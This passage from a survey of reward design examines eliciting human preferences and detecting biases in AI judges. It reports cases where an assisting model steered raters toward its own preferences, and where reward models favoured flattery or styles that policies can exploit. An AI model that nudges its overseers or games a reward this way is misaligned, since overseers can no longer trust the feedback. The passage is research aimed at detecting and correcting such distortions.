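DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow was an early example. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues wrote 23 rules for it, such as not making threats and not claiming to have a body (*Improving Alignment of Dialogue Agents via Targeted Human Judgements*, 2022). Raters tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule and then judged whether it had. They also chose which of several responses they preferred overall. The researchers trained one model to predict rule violations and another to predict preferences, then used both to train Sparrow. People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time, about a third as often as with an earlier chatbot.

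*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) split judgements of long answers in a similar way. Raters marked irrelevant or repetitive passages, false or unsupported facts, and missing information. Each kind of error had its own reward model, and policies trained on the combined reward did better than policies trained on ordinary overall preferences. The researchers chose the weights, and changing the weight for relevance made the answers longer or shorter, so the same human judgements could lead to quite different behaviour.

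In both projects, people answered the narrow questions and the researchers decided how much each answer counted. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) reverses this arrangement. A language model scores each response on features such as factual accuracy and readability, and the researchers fit the weights to people's choices between whole responses. If aᵢ(A) is the score of response A on feature i, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

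P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ wᵢ(aᵢ(A) − aᵢ(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the hidden score replaced by a weighted sum. The resulting reward held up better under best-of-n selection than an ordinary reward model, and a developer can read its weights. But the answers still come from the assisting model, and if it consistently rates confident-sounding text as factually accurate, the weight on accuracy will reward a confident tone.

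Fitting takes the weights from people, which seems to meet the second condition, but it works only as well as people's overall choices, and decomposition was supposed to help where those choices are unreliable. Suppose two flood-barrier reports differ only in whether the discount rate is reasonable. If raters always noticed the difference and chose the sound report 90% of the time, the fitted weight would be ln 9, or about 2.20. If only a fifth of them notice and the others choose at random, the sound report wins 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58% of the time, and the weight falls to about 0.32. Even if an economist then judged every discount rate correctly, her answers would have little effect on the reward.

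Leaving out a question can also distort the weights. If reports that cover upkeep also tend to cite more sources, and nobody asks about upkeep, the fitted weight for sources will include some of the value that people place on upkeep. The policy can then earn that reward just by adding citations. Developers could reduce the first problem by fitting weights to the choices raters make after seeing the specialists' answers. This gives raters the relevant facts but makes them depend on whoever selected those facts.

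### Dividing the work among specialists

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* avoids having anyone choose weights, but only for a narrow kind of question. Each question has K possible answers, exactly one of which is correct, and each answer has its own specialist. In a medical case, for example, one possible answer might be a heart condition, and its specialist would be a cardiologist. The method picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer in her field is correct.

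The specialists' rejections alone are enough to estimate how accurate an AI system is. Let q be the share of rejected options that the system avoided choosing. Its estimated accuracy is then

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the rejected one 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. The estimate is below 90% because a system can avoid the rejected option and still choose another wrong one. The formula follows from the random choice of specialist, so an assisting model's preferences cannot affect the recombination rule.

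The method needs more labels. To match the precision of n ordinary labels, it needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) rejections, or about 3.9 times as many in the example. It also magnifies the specialists' mistakes, since an error of one percentage point in q moves the estimated accuracy by three points. The researchers report that the estimates worked on standard tests for language models, and that an automated search could use them to design better AI agents without a full set of correct answers.

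Preferences rarely fit these requirements. An economist, an engineer and a resident might each find a serious fault in all five flood-barrier reports, or they might all accept two of them. In either case, the formula would have no single correct option to recover, and someone would still have to decide whether a weak cost estimate is worse than a plan that neglects the poorer streets.

### Tests against people's own preferences

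Most of the evidence about decomposition therefore concerns accuracy on questions with an answer key. Researchers can use the key to find subquestions that people answered wrongly or essential points that the decomposition left out, but not to check whether the weights match what people want. A method could get every question in FACTS Search right and still give citations too much weight in a flood-barrier report.

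Attune, one of the sets used by Shi and colleagues, comes closer to testing this. It contains 800 pairs of chatbot replies, and the correct answer for each pair is the reply preferred by the person in the original conversation. On the 412 test pairs, unaided groups matched that person's choice 46.1% of the time, groups using delegation 44.7%, Top-N 50.2%, and Sonnet alone 53.4%. A coin toss would match about half of the choices, so neither the groups using delegation nor the unaided groups showed any sign of recovering people's preferences.

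The raters scored poorly partly because they were predicting a stranger's taste without seeing the earlier conversation. In one pair, the person preferred a reply about the effects of music that ended with a question about a film they had watched. All three unaided raters chose that reply too. The three raters using delegation saw subquestions from Gemini that presented the film reference as a mistake because the user's message didn't mention a film, and all three chose the other reply. The reference might have made sense in light of the earlier conversation.

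A second example shows how a split can pass on the assisting model's preference to raters even when each question looks reasonable. A user worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. One reply discussed that specific worry and ended with a question, while the other began with general reassurance. The two shared much of their remaining text. The user preferred the first reply, as did all three unaided raters. Gemini generated a question about which reply offered more empathetic and detailed validation, and filled in the second reply both as the answer and as the better reply overall. The three raters who saw these answers all chose the second reply. They spent 57 to 347 seconds on the task, compared with 27 to 80 seconds for the unaided raters.

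The researchers picked both examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often this happens. They write that in the second example, "each step was the model's own preference restated". One subquestion that could have counted against the second reply asked whether the two replies used the same text in the middle and at the end. Gemini answered yes but didn't use that answer when it judged which reply was better.

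## Can the AI ask people what they want?

Splitting an evaluation gives people narrower questions about an output. An assisting model can also ask people about their preferences and build the reward from their answers. For the flood-barrier reports, it might ask the council's engineer how much uncertainty she can accept in a cost estimate, or whether she would give up some detail for a shorter report. She might not have thought to mention either in a written request. The model then uses her answers to score reports she never sees.

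If the model can ask about gaps in a request instead of filling them with defaults, it could avoid mistakes like the 40-page limit that nobody asked for. But the model still chooses the questions and interprets the answers.

### Five minutes of questions

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. GATE lets people answer in their own words and adapts each question to what they have already said. People who write a prompt can also say anything they like, but nobody follows up on what they leave out. Labeling examples only lets people accept or reject each one, even if the examples are well chosen.

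GPT-4 receives a task description and the conversation so far, with an instruction to write the question that would reveal the most new information. The question should be short, free of jargon and about something new. No formula calculates which question is most informative, so the choice depends on GPT-4's own estimate of what might matter. The researchers tried open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions, and invented cases for the person to judge.

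The GATE study tested the method on three tasks: predicting which online articles a person would want to read, when she thinks it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text she would accept as email addresses. Each of the 388 participants spent up to five minutes using one method. Some answered GPT-4's questions, others wrote a description of their preferences, and two further groups in the article task labelled real articles. Everyone then judged test cases (16 articles, 28 situations or 54 strings), and GPT-4 used their earlier responses to estimate the probability that they would say yes to each. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if she said no. The main measure also gave credit for reaching a good score quickly.

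In a preregistered analysis, open-ended questions did significantly better than written descriptions for articles and emails, and about as well for the moral question. Li and colleagues give the size of the gains only in charts. Much of the advantage was speed; after the full five minutes, the general pattern was the same, but many of the differences were no longer statistically significant.

The email result is also weaker than it sounds, because open-ended questions beat written descriptions but did not significantly beat GPT-4's predictions with no information about the person. The written descriptions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information did. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

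Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding, especially when the questions were yes-or-no. People who wrote descriptions also overestimated how much they had covered. For articles, they rated their coverage 5.3 out of 7 on average before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterward.

A model can ask poor questions too. Mixtral, an open model, did about as well as GPT-4 on average in the article task, but it tended to keep asking about the first interest a person mentioned. One participant said he loved post-apocalyptic fiction and got more than ten questions in a row about it. When he asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether he had read about running as preparation for a post-apocalyptic scenario.

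### A conversation about respect

People may find it easier to say what they want when they can see an example. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) introduces Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a system that therefore combines questions with examples of an AI agent's behaviour. In the paper's main example, four agents each own a quarter of a small grid that contains apples and rubbish. The user wants one of the agents to pick apples "respectfully" and has to explain what that means.

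The system starts with more than 1,000 recordings of the agent's behaviour. It groups similar recordings and shows the user the most typical one from each group, so that a few examples cover a wide range of behaviour. The user says whether the agent acted respectfully and why. A language model then guesses which features she is basing her judgements on and suggests others. For example, it might guess that she cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggest that picking up rubbish or stealing apples could count too. She can accept or reject these suggestions, and go back to the examples if she changes her mind.

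Next, a language model classifies recordings that the user hasn't seen, and the system asks her about the one it is least sure of. It measures uncertainty as

U = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

where the two probabilities are those the model gives to each word as its answer. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, U is 0.9, and if they are 0.99 and 0.01, U is 0.02. The same model serves as the finished reward. It reads the whole conversation and a text version of a new recording, and gives a reward of 1 if "respectful" is the likelier answer and 0 otherwise. The user's explanations therefore don't have to be converted into code or numerical weights.

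*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) reports two studies of this system, which ran on older OpenAI models. In the first, 21 people defined respect in the orchard. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in scenarios from the Moral Machine. After the conversation, each person labelled 50 cases, and the researchers checked how well different rewards predicted 20 of those labels. The networks in the table are small neural networks that learned from labels alone.

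| Source of the reward | Accuracy, respect | Accuracy, self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 68% | 65% |
| User's explanations without the reflective questions | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 of the same person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

Each figure for respect is the average of the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. The reflective conversation helped in both studies, but the second had only nine people and its result is borderline (p = 0.05). The two papers differ on whether the version without reflection included the user's explanation of the most uncertain example, which might account for part of the gain.

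Pooling everyone's labels failed for respect because people meant different things by it. They used 12 criteria between them, and only one pair of participants used the same set. In the driving study, eight of the nine participants considered the number of casualties and eight considered traffic rules, so one person's labels were a good guide to another's.

The conversation needed only four to six examples per person, rather than 30 labels, but it appears to take longer. The driving conversation averaged about 18 minutes. At the speed participants labelled cases afterwards, 30 labels would take about seven minutes, and a network trained on them was 14 points more accurate. For respect, the conversation took 16 minutes and 30 labels would take about eight, but the conversation led to accuracy nine points higher. These comparisons are rough because participants may have labelled faster after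 practising in the conversation.

### Asking about one feature at a time

A comparison between two outputs reveals which one a person prefers but not why. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, add questions about the reasons. In their test task, people choose between mushrooms that differ in six features, such as colour, smell and weight. They say which mushroom they prefer overall, which one they prefer on each feature, and which features mattered to their choice. Training combines the errors in predicting the two kinds of preference:

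loss = (1 − β) × error on whole mushrooms + β × error on features

A value of β = 0.5, which gives both equal weight, worked best.

The method also assumes that the person doesn't care about features she doesn't mention. If she chooses a mushroom for its colour alone, she should make the same choice if the two mushrooms swapped weights. The software can therefore create new comparisons by swapping the unmentioned features in every possible combination. If she names one feature out of six, a single answer produces up to 2⁵ − 1 = 31 extra comparisons. This saves a lot of work if the assumption is right, but some of those comparisons will have the wrong label if she cared about smell and forgot to say so.

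In simulations and in a study with 36 people, the combined method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than a method that used only ordinary choices, especially when only a few features mattered. People who also described the important features did not take significantly longer or find the task significantly harder than people who only made choices. Those who answered the feature questions without giving a description took longer and found it harder.

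But the participants applied scoring rules the researchers had given them, so the study doesn't show whether people can list the reasons for their own tastes. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that some preferences don't divide into features. Someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about colour, size or bounce.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a related problem in robotics, how to interpret a person's silence. A person guides a robot arm several times to show it how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She always keeps the cup upright, but its distance from a laptop varies. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care how close the cup gets to the laptop or was too busy keeping the cup level to control the distance.

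Their method calculates how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this with simulations in which the feature did or did not influence the movement, and picks the set of features the person most probably neglected. The robot then names these features, for example with "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests more demonstrations. To learn the reward, it relies mainly on the new demonstrations for the features it named and on the original ones for the rest. In simulation, this recovered the intended reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random features.

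A language model can narrow what the robot asks about before it asks anything. In a version of the simulation with eight features, GPT-5.2 decided which ones a typical person would consider necessary for the task, and the method dropped the others. This worked because the simulated person was indifferent to the extra objects, an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. A real person who wanted the cup kept away from the apple might never be asked about it.

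Twelve people then tried the method with a real robot arm. The researchers told them all four goals and chose in advance which feature the robot would name, so this part tested only the effect of the request. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on average when the robot named the neglected feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot requested more demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed what it had learned.

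Most of this gain seems to have come from the robot having information about what people were attending to. Without the special weighting, the same demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming a feature did not significantly reduce people's workload, and only five of the 12 participants preferred this form of request.

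### When the question changes the answer

Participants in the robot study also became less consistent on the features that the robot had not named. Merker and colleagues think people paid less attention to goals that did not seem to be in doubt. The weighting accounts for this, but an ordinary learning method could underestimate how much people cared about those goals.

In the orchard study, the suggestions changed what some people meant by respect. Blair and colleagues name five participants who reconsidered their definitions after seeing the alternatives. They count this as a benefit of reflection, but it could also be anchoring, as when annotators adopted GPT-4's suggested themes.

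The accuracy figures can't distinguish users who learned something from users who just went along with the model's suggestion, because people labelled the test cases after the conversation. If the model suggests that respectful agents pick up rubbish and the user adopts the idea, her labels will reflect it. The reward model is given the same conversation, so it will predict those labels well either way.

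Li and colleagues looked for such an effect in GATE. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after answering GPT-4's questions with the share who said yes after writing a description, and found no overall shift. This is somewhat reassuring about brief, neutral questions, but the comparison would miss changes that cancel out, such as one person becoming stricter about theft while another becomes more lenient.

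Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues deliberately changed people's answers in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, which is the clearest evidence that a question can change the answer. Participants learned the scoring rules of a driving game and then compared short stretches of driving. An algorithm that learns from such choices might assume that people prefer the stretch that earned more points, or the one with better decisions. These can differ. Buying a lottery ticket, for example, is usually a poor decision even if the ticket wins.

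Showing participants the relevant score for each stretch, or training them to calculate it, brought their choices closer to whichever assumption used that score. In another test, with nine people per group, the researchers changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices significantly towards counting points. Asking which "reflects better decision-making" moved them slightly towards judging decisions, but not significantly.

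The effects were not always as intended. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about expected results, but the significant shift was towards judging the quality of decisions.

In most of the experiments, the influenced choices produced rewards that more often led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had taught participants the scoring rules, so their goal stayed the same throughout, and choices that better fit the algorithm could make that goal easier to recover. A better fit wasn't always enough, though. People trained to count points did so reliably, but the reward learned from their choices performed worse than the one learned from untrained people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a limit on what such choices can reveal about the scoring rules.

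The same influence can distort a reward when the assumption leaves out something people care about. Suppose report A's better calculations are worth 1.4 reward points to the consultancy's raters, and report B's better treatment of the poorer streets is worth 2.0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 35% of raters pick A when asked which report they prefer, but 80% pick A when asked which has the sounder calculations. The answers about calculations are more consistent, and they fit an algorithm that assumes raters judge only calculations. A reward learned from them is useful if the developer wants a score for calculations and will ask about the streets separately. If it is used to score the whole report, it ranks A above B even though raters value B more overall, every rater answered honestly and no rater's values changed. The driving game could not reveal this problem because its scoring rules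 contained everything the participants were supposed to care about.

### What the model still has to guess

A few answers can't cover every case that training will produce, however good the questions are. The model has to predict the rest, and its predictions depend partly on how it interprets the answers, so two models can build different rewards from the same interview. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4's conversations to GPT-4o, open-ended questions still did best for articles but fell behind on emails. One participant had answered "no" when asked whether an address should contain a full stop after the @ sign. GPT-4o predicted that he would reject "user@domain.edu", while GPT-4 correctly predicted that he would accept it. The researchers call his answer noisy, but he may only have meant that a full stop wasn't required.

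Having a model answer the questions in people's place would not solve this. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play invented personas and interviewed it instead of people. The results broadly predicted which methods would work best with real people for articles and emails, but not for the moral question.

The orchard and driving studies give the most direct measure of wrong guesses. After a conversation of more than 15 minutes, the reward model still misjudged about a third of new cases (32% for respect and 35% for the self-driving car). Blair and colleagues did not measure whether these errors leaned in one direction, as they would if the model filled gaps in every conversation with its own idea of respect.

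## How can a developer tell whose preferences a reward follows?

An accuracy figure, such as the 68% in the orchard study, measures how often a reward is wrong but not which outputs its errors favor. The agreement rate on ordinary outputs has the same weakness. The judge that overrated any draft with a quotation from an unnamed expert disagreed with people on only 1.5% of random pairs. A check of 200 pairs would typically find three disagreements, and about one check in twenty would find none. Disagreement among people makes the quirk even harder to detect. If the judge matches individual raters about 80% of the time, the margin of error is 2.5 points even with 1,000 pairs, which is larger than the quirk's whole effect on the agreement rate.

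A developer has to look for quirks deliberately. Four tests can help: changing the assisting model, changing the outputs, training on the reward, and working backwards from the labels.

### Replacing the assisting model

The easiest test is to give the same job to a model from another family, since no person has to read the reports. The consultancy could have a second model relabel 1,000 pairs of flood-barrier reports, fit a reward to each set of labels, and compare the weights on length, citations and bulleted summaries. If bulleted summaries are worth 1.5 points in one reward and 0.2 in the other, at least one of the models probably has a bias that people don't share, though the test doesn't show which.

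The test also misses quirks that the models share. Suppose the first model scores a report at h + s + q₁ and the second at h + s + q₂, where h is the human value, s is a shared quirk, and q₁ and q₂ are quirks specific to each model. The scores differ by q₁ − q₂. Because h and s both cancel, the developer can't tell the shared quirk from the human value.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both miss a multiple-choice question. On Helm, a public leaderboard with answers from 71 models, pairs of models matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company matched more often, but a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated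 connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even across companies.

Some of this overlap may be harmless. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and if the answer key is wrong, models that know the right answer will all seem to make the same mistake. In another dataset from Kim and colleagues, which is closer to what a judge does, twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the same résumé-job pairs by hand. For a typical pair of models from different companies, deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because an error in a human rating shifts every model's deviation in the same direction.

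Shared errors affect judging directly. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured two models' similarity by how much they agree beyond the chance agreement expected from their accuracy. Nine judge models marked other models' answers without a reference answer. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but 67% of the answers from a Llama model that was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

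Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. A developer who replaces one leading model with an equally capable rival may therefore miss more quirks than one who picks a less obvious replacement. The findings come from older models and mostly from questions with right answers, so they are weak evidence about shared tastes such as the preference for Markdown in Soumik's study.

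Replacing the assisting AI with a weaker model gives more contrast but can still miss a quirk that both models share. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a verbosity bias of 0.547 for a small Qwen model and roughly 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax. Swapping one for the other would reveal the difference of about 0.42 but not the roughly 0.13 they share.

### Changing one feature at a time

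A developer needs human judgements to find a shared quirk. The developer can change one feature of an output and compare the effect on the AI's score with the effect on people's choices.

It is hard to change only one feature of an answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* had a language model rewrite an answer to add a feature, such as jargon, then rewrite the result to remove it. The paper compared these two rewritten versions, so most side effects of rewriting were present in both. For each of five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

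The study compared how often people and models picked the version with the feature, and counted how often a model's choice conflicted with the human majority on the same pair. Both measures are needed because a model and a group of people could each pick the flattering answer half the time and still disagree about every pair. Reward models picked flattering answers about as often as people did, but often in different pairs. Across all features, models went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

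The Bradley-Terry formula can express such a quirk in reward points. Suppose the consultancy adds a bulleted summary to 100 reports. People prefer the version with the summary 57% of the time, a reward gap of ln(0.57/0.43) = 0.28. The judge picks it 87% of the time, a gap of 1.90. The judge therefore overvalues the summary by about 1.6 points. With 100 pairs, people's true rate could be from about 47% to 67%, which puts the quirk between 1.2 and 2.0 points.

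This takes 300 human judgements per feature if three people judge each pair. Raters can save time by reading only the changed pages, although someone who has read all sixty pages might judge the summary differently. The main limitation is that this can only test features somebody has already thought of. The rewriting model may also apply a different standard of "vague" than people do.

Once developers have found a quirk this way, they can train against it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* added training pairs in which the version with the unwanted feature always lost. This reduced the known quirks but left much of them in place. The models' conflicts with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people picked the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Performance on a standard test of reward models stayed about the same.

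### Training on the reward and asking people

A developer can also test for a quirk without guessing what it is, by optimising a policy against the reward in stages and having people compare its outputs at each stage with those of the starting model. If the reward keeps rising while people's approval falls, the reward includes something they don't want. Li and colleagues' study of Chinese and English answers followed roughly this pattern.

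The people have to judge without the assisting model, because its advice could pull their verdicts towards its own. The developer also has to keep those verdicts out of training, or they stop being an independent check. Zhou kept the answer key out of training in the main mathematics experiment for the same reason. For a flood-barrier report, people's verdicts would replace the key.

The test must also optimise at least as hard as the real training will. With the unnamed-expert quirk, human value rose until the judge was choosing among 17 drafts, so a test that picked the best of 16 would have missed the quirk that a test with 300 drafts would have revealed.

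This makes it the most demanding of the four tests. If an expert needs a working day to compare two reports, 100 comparisons at each of four stages take 400 working days, and each result still has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Selecting the best of many drafts avoids the training runs, but experts must still read the reports.

For tasks with right answers, Zhou describes an early warning that takes less work. The developer multiplies the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts before training by the share of answers that are wrong. In the main experiment, this was 0.65 × 0.79, or about 0.51. In the settings Zhou tried, the higher this product was, the further the judge's acceptance rate later rose above accuracy. A developer could use it to decide where human checking is most urgent.

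Approval can fall even when the assisting model isn't the cause, because a reward model can generalise badly from labels that match the intended preference, as experiments by Gao and colleagues showed. To find out whether it is, the developer can train a second reward model on the same number of human labels and optimise a policy against it equally hard. If approval falls further under the AI-labelled reward, that is evidence of a quirk in the assisting model. Measuring approval also misses faults that people overlook. Raters who don't notice a mistaken discount rate deep in a long report will approve of a policy that has learned to make such mistakes.

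### Working backwards from the labels

In Constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to produce labels. Inverse Constitutional AI starts with the labels and looks for a short list of principles that reproduces them. A language model suggests principles that could explain individual choices, such as "pick the report that states its uncertainty". Software merges similar suggestions, checks how well each one predicts the labels, and keeps the best. In the Cambridge doctoral thesis *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, Findeis (2026) used the method to find biases in feedback data automatically and to compare the preferences of different people and groups.

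The thesis also presents Feedback Forensics, a toolkit built on this method that measures which traits of style, tone and character the labels encourage. A developer can use it to compare labels from experts, non-experts and language models.

Suppose people and the judge label the same 1,000 pairs of flood-barrier reports, and a language model marks which report in each pair sounds more confident. If people pick that report 52% of the time and the judge picks it 71% of the time, the judge's preference for confident-sounding reports is probably a quirk. If people and the judge had labelled different pairs, the gap could reflect a difference between the reports.

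This takes little work if the human labels already exist, and it can reveal quirks that nobody thought to test. But it only finds correlations. The confident reports might also have been better argued, and the judge might have noticed this when the raters did not. The developer can check by changing only the tone of the reports. The model that suggests principles can also obscure a quirk by describing it favourably. For example, it might call a preference for its own style "clear writing", and a person reading the list would see nothing wrong.

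*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* makes a simpler comparison, using features chosen in advance. In the rewritten pairs, these features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. The reward models may have learned some of their preference for these features from human labels. In a sample of their training data, people chose the answer formatted as a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer was not. A developer should therefore check the original human labels before blaming an AI judge.

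### Panels of judges

The simplest correction is to replace a single judge with a panel. This reduces random errors and lets some of the judges' separate quirks cancel out, but shared errors limit the benefit. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. By the same formula, no number of judges with this correlation could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

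On 5.1% of the items, all nine judges were wrong. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item in the whole set. In 51% of these shared errors, the judges answered "contradiction", which was the right answer for only 16.5% of all items.

AI judges can give false confidence when they all agree. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. The judges still shared errors when they differed in model family, prompt style or training seed. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, repeated votes from a single Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 on one test set.

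Zhou's experiments with panels showed that training makes the problem worse. Zhou also gives a mathematical argument that changing the voting rule won't fix it. The argument assumes that every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks. Then, under any rule where an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection, more plausible wrong answers are at least as likely to pass as less plausible ones. A panel needs a member that checks something other than plausibility, such as one that solves the problem before seeing the answer.

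### Sending selected comparisons to people

Routing, also called hybrid preference routing, has the AI label most comparisons and people label those where their judgement should help most. *RLTHF* (2025) trains a reward model on AI labels, uses its scores to find labels that are probably wrong, and has people correct them. The improved reward model then relabels the full dataset. People labelled 6–7% of the comparisons, and the resulting policies had higher win rates than policies trained entirely on human labels.

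On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the win rate was 49.2% with AI labels alone, 52.5% after adding as many randomly chosen human labels as *RLTHF* used, and 55.7% with human labels throughout. *RLTHF* did better than all three, so the choice of which comparisons humans labelled mattered. *RLTHF* attributes its advantage over full human labelling partly to noise and bias in the human labels. That is plausible, but if so, a higher win rate doesn't prove that the policy follows the raters more closely.

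Routing is better at finding random errors than quirks. If the judge always favours bulleted summaries, a reward model trained on its labels will too, so labels that favour them won't look wrong and the ones that break the pattern will stand out instead. The delegation experiments by Xu and colleagues showed that selecting by the model's confidence has a similar weakness.

A developer can guard against this by choosing some of the human comparisons at random. If the consultancy can afford 1,000 comparisons, it might send people 800 pairs the judge is unsure about and 200 random ones. The random pairs will include some that the judge gets wrong with confidence, and they also make a statistical correction possible.

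### Subtracting the average bias

This correction is called prediction-powered inference. Suppose the judge scores 10,000 reports and gives them an average of 7.2 points. People score another 200, chosen at random from the same source. On those 200, the judge averages 7.3 and people average 6.1, so the judge's mean excess is 1.2. The corrected average for the 10,000 reports is

7.2 − 1.2 = 6.0

The judge's bias appears in both numbers and cancels out on average. The result can also be more precise than the human scores alone. If the standard deviation is 2.0 for people's scores, 2.4 for the judge's and 1.3 for the difference between them, the 200 human scores alone give a margin of error of about 0.28 points. The correction reduces it to 0.19. Reaching that margin with human scores alone would take about 440 of them.

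The general formula, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, multiplies the AI's scores by a number λ in both places:

corrected mean = λ × (AI's mean on all items) + mean of (human score − λ × AI score) on the sample

The example uses λ = 1, while λ = 0 ignores the AI judge. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the judge is biased, and a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as the human sample alone. But the human sample has to represent the full set. If people score only doubtful cases, the judge may overrate those by a different amount than it overrates the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings of models where earlier human answers influence which models people compare next.

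The consultancy can use a corrected average to judge how good its reports are overall, but that doesn't correct the reward for each report. Suppose half the reports have a bulleted summary, and the judge overrates those by 2.4 points and scores the rest correctly. Its mean excess is still 1.2 points.

| Report | People's score | Judge's score | Minus the overall excess | Minus the excess for its group |
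|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no bullets | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| B, bullets | 6.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 6.0 |

Subtracting 1.2 from both scores doesn't change the gap between them, so B still wins and a policy trained on the corrected scores would learn the same preference for bullets. Estimating the excess separately for each group restores the right order, but the consultancy has to know that bullets matter, for example from one of the earlier tests, and have enough human scores in each group. Ten yes-or-no features create 1,024 groups, far too many for 200 scored reports.

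### Correcting the training itself

Researchers have recently applied the same idea to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The loss measures how badly a candidate policy or reward model fits the labels. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, compute

corrected loss = loss on AI labels − (loss on the sample with AI labels − loss on the sample with human labels)

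This is still an average, but the correction differs for each candidate policy. A policy that favours bullets fits the judge's labels better than it fits people's, so the correction raises its loss. This lets training change which outputs the policy favours, whereas subtracting the same number from every score would not.

In the main tests, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the preference labels at random and restored the correct label for 20% of the pairs. On summaries, the corrected method won 78.8% of comparisons with reference answers, while ordinary training won 65.0% on the mixed labels and 80.4% on fully correct labels. Random flips don't reproduce an AI's quirks. In a more realistic test on dialogue, a small Qwen model supplied the biased labels and a larger one stood in for people. The win rates were 79.1% with the correction, 72.3% without it and 83.7% when the larger model labelled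 every pair. Because both labellers were Qwen models, the test provides little evidence about quirks that models share but people don't. *DeDPO* (2026) uses a similar correction to train image generators.

The number of human labels limits how well such a correction works. If 1% of drafts quote an unnamed expert, a sample of 200 pairs will contain about four in which only one draft does. The correction for that quirk would depend on those four human choices, no matter how many AI labels were added.

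Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, respond by deliberately leaving some bias in place when the human sample is too small to correct it reliably. At each training step, their ideal amount of correction is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the AI's bias, n is the number of human labels used in that step, and S is the variation in the human signal that the AI's labels can't explain. The remaining bias is (1 − a)B. If B² equals S/n, half the bias remains. With four times as many human labels, a fifth remains. This can improve overall accuracy, but it means that the quirk stays partly in the reward by design.

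Frankel and colleagues tested the method with AI labellers that had real biases towards particular response styles. People's labels covered 5% of the comparisons. With a labeller that agreed with people 74% of the time, the final reward model was right on 78% of test pairs. Human labels alone gave 66%, pooling both kinds of label gave 68%, and an earlier method designed to remove all the bias gave 71%. But the method also reached 71%, five points more than human labels alone, even with an untrained labeller that agreed with people only at chance level. Such a labeller provides no information about people's preferences, so something other than better use of its labels must explain that gain, and it might explain part of the other gains too.

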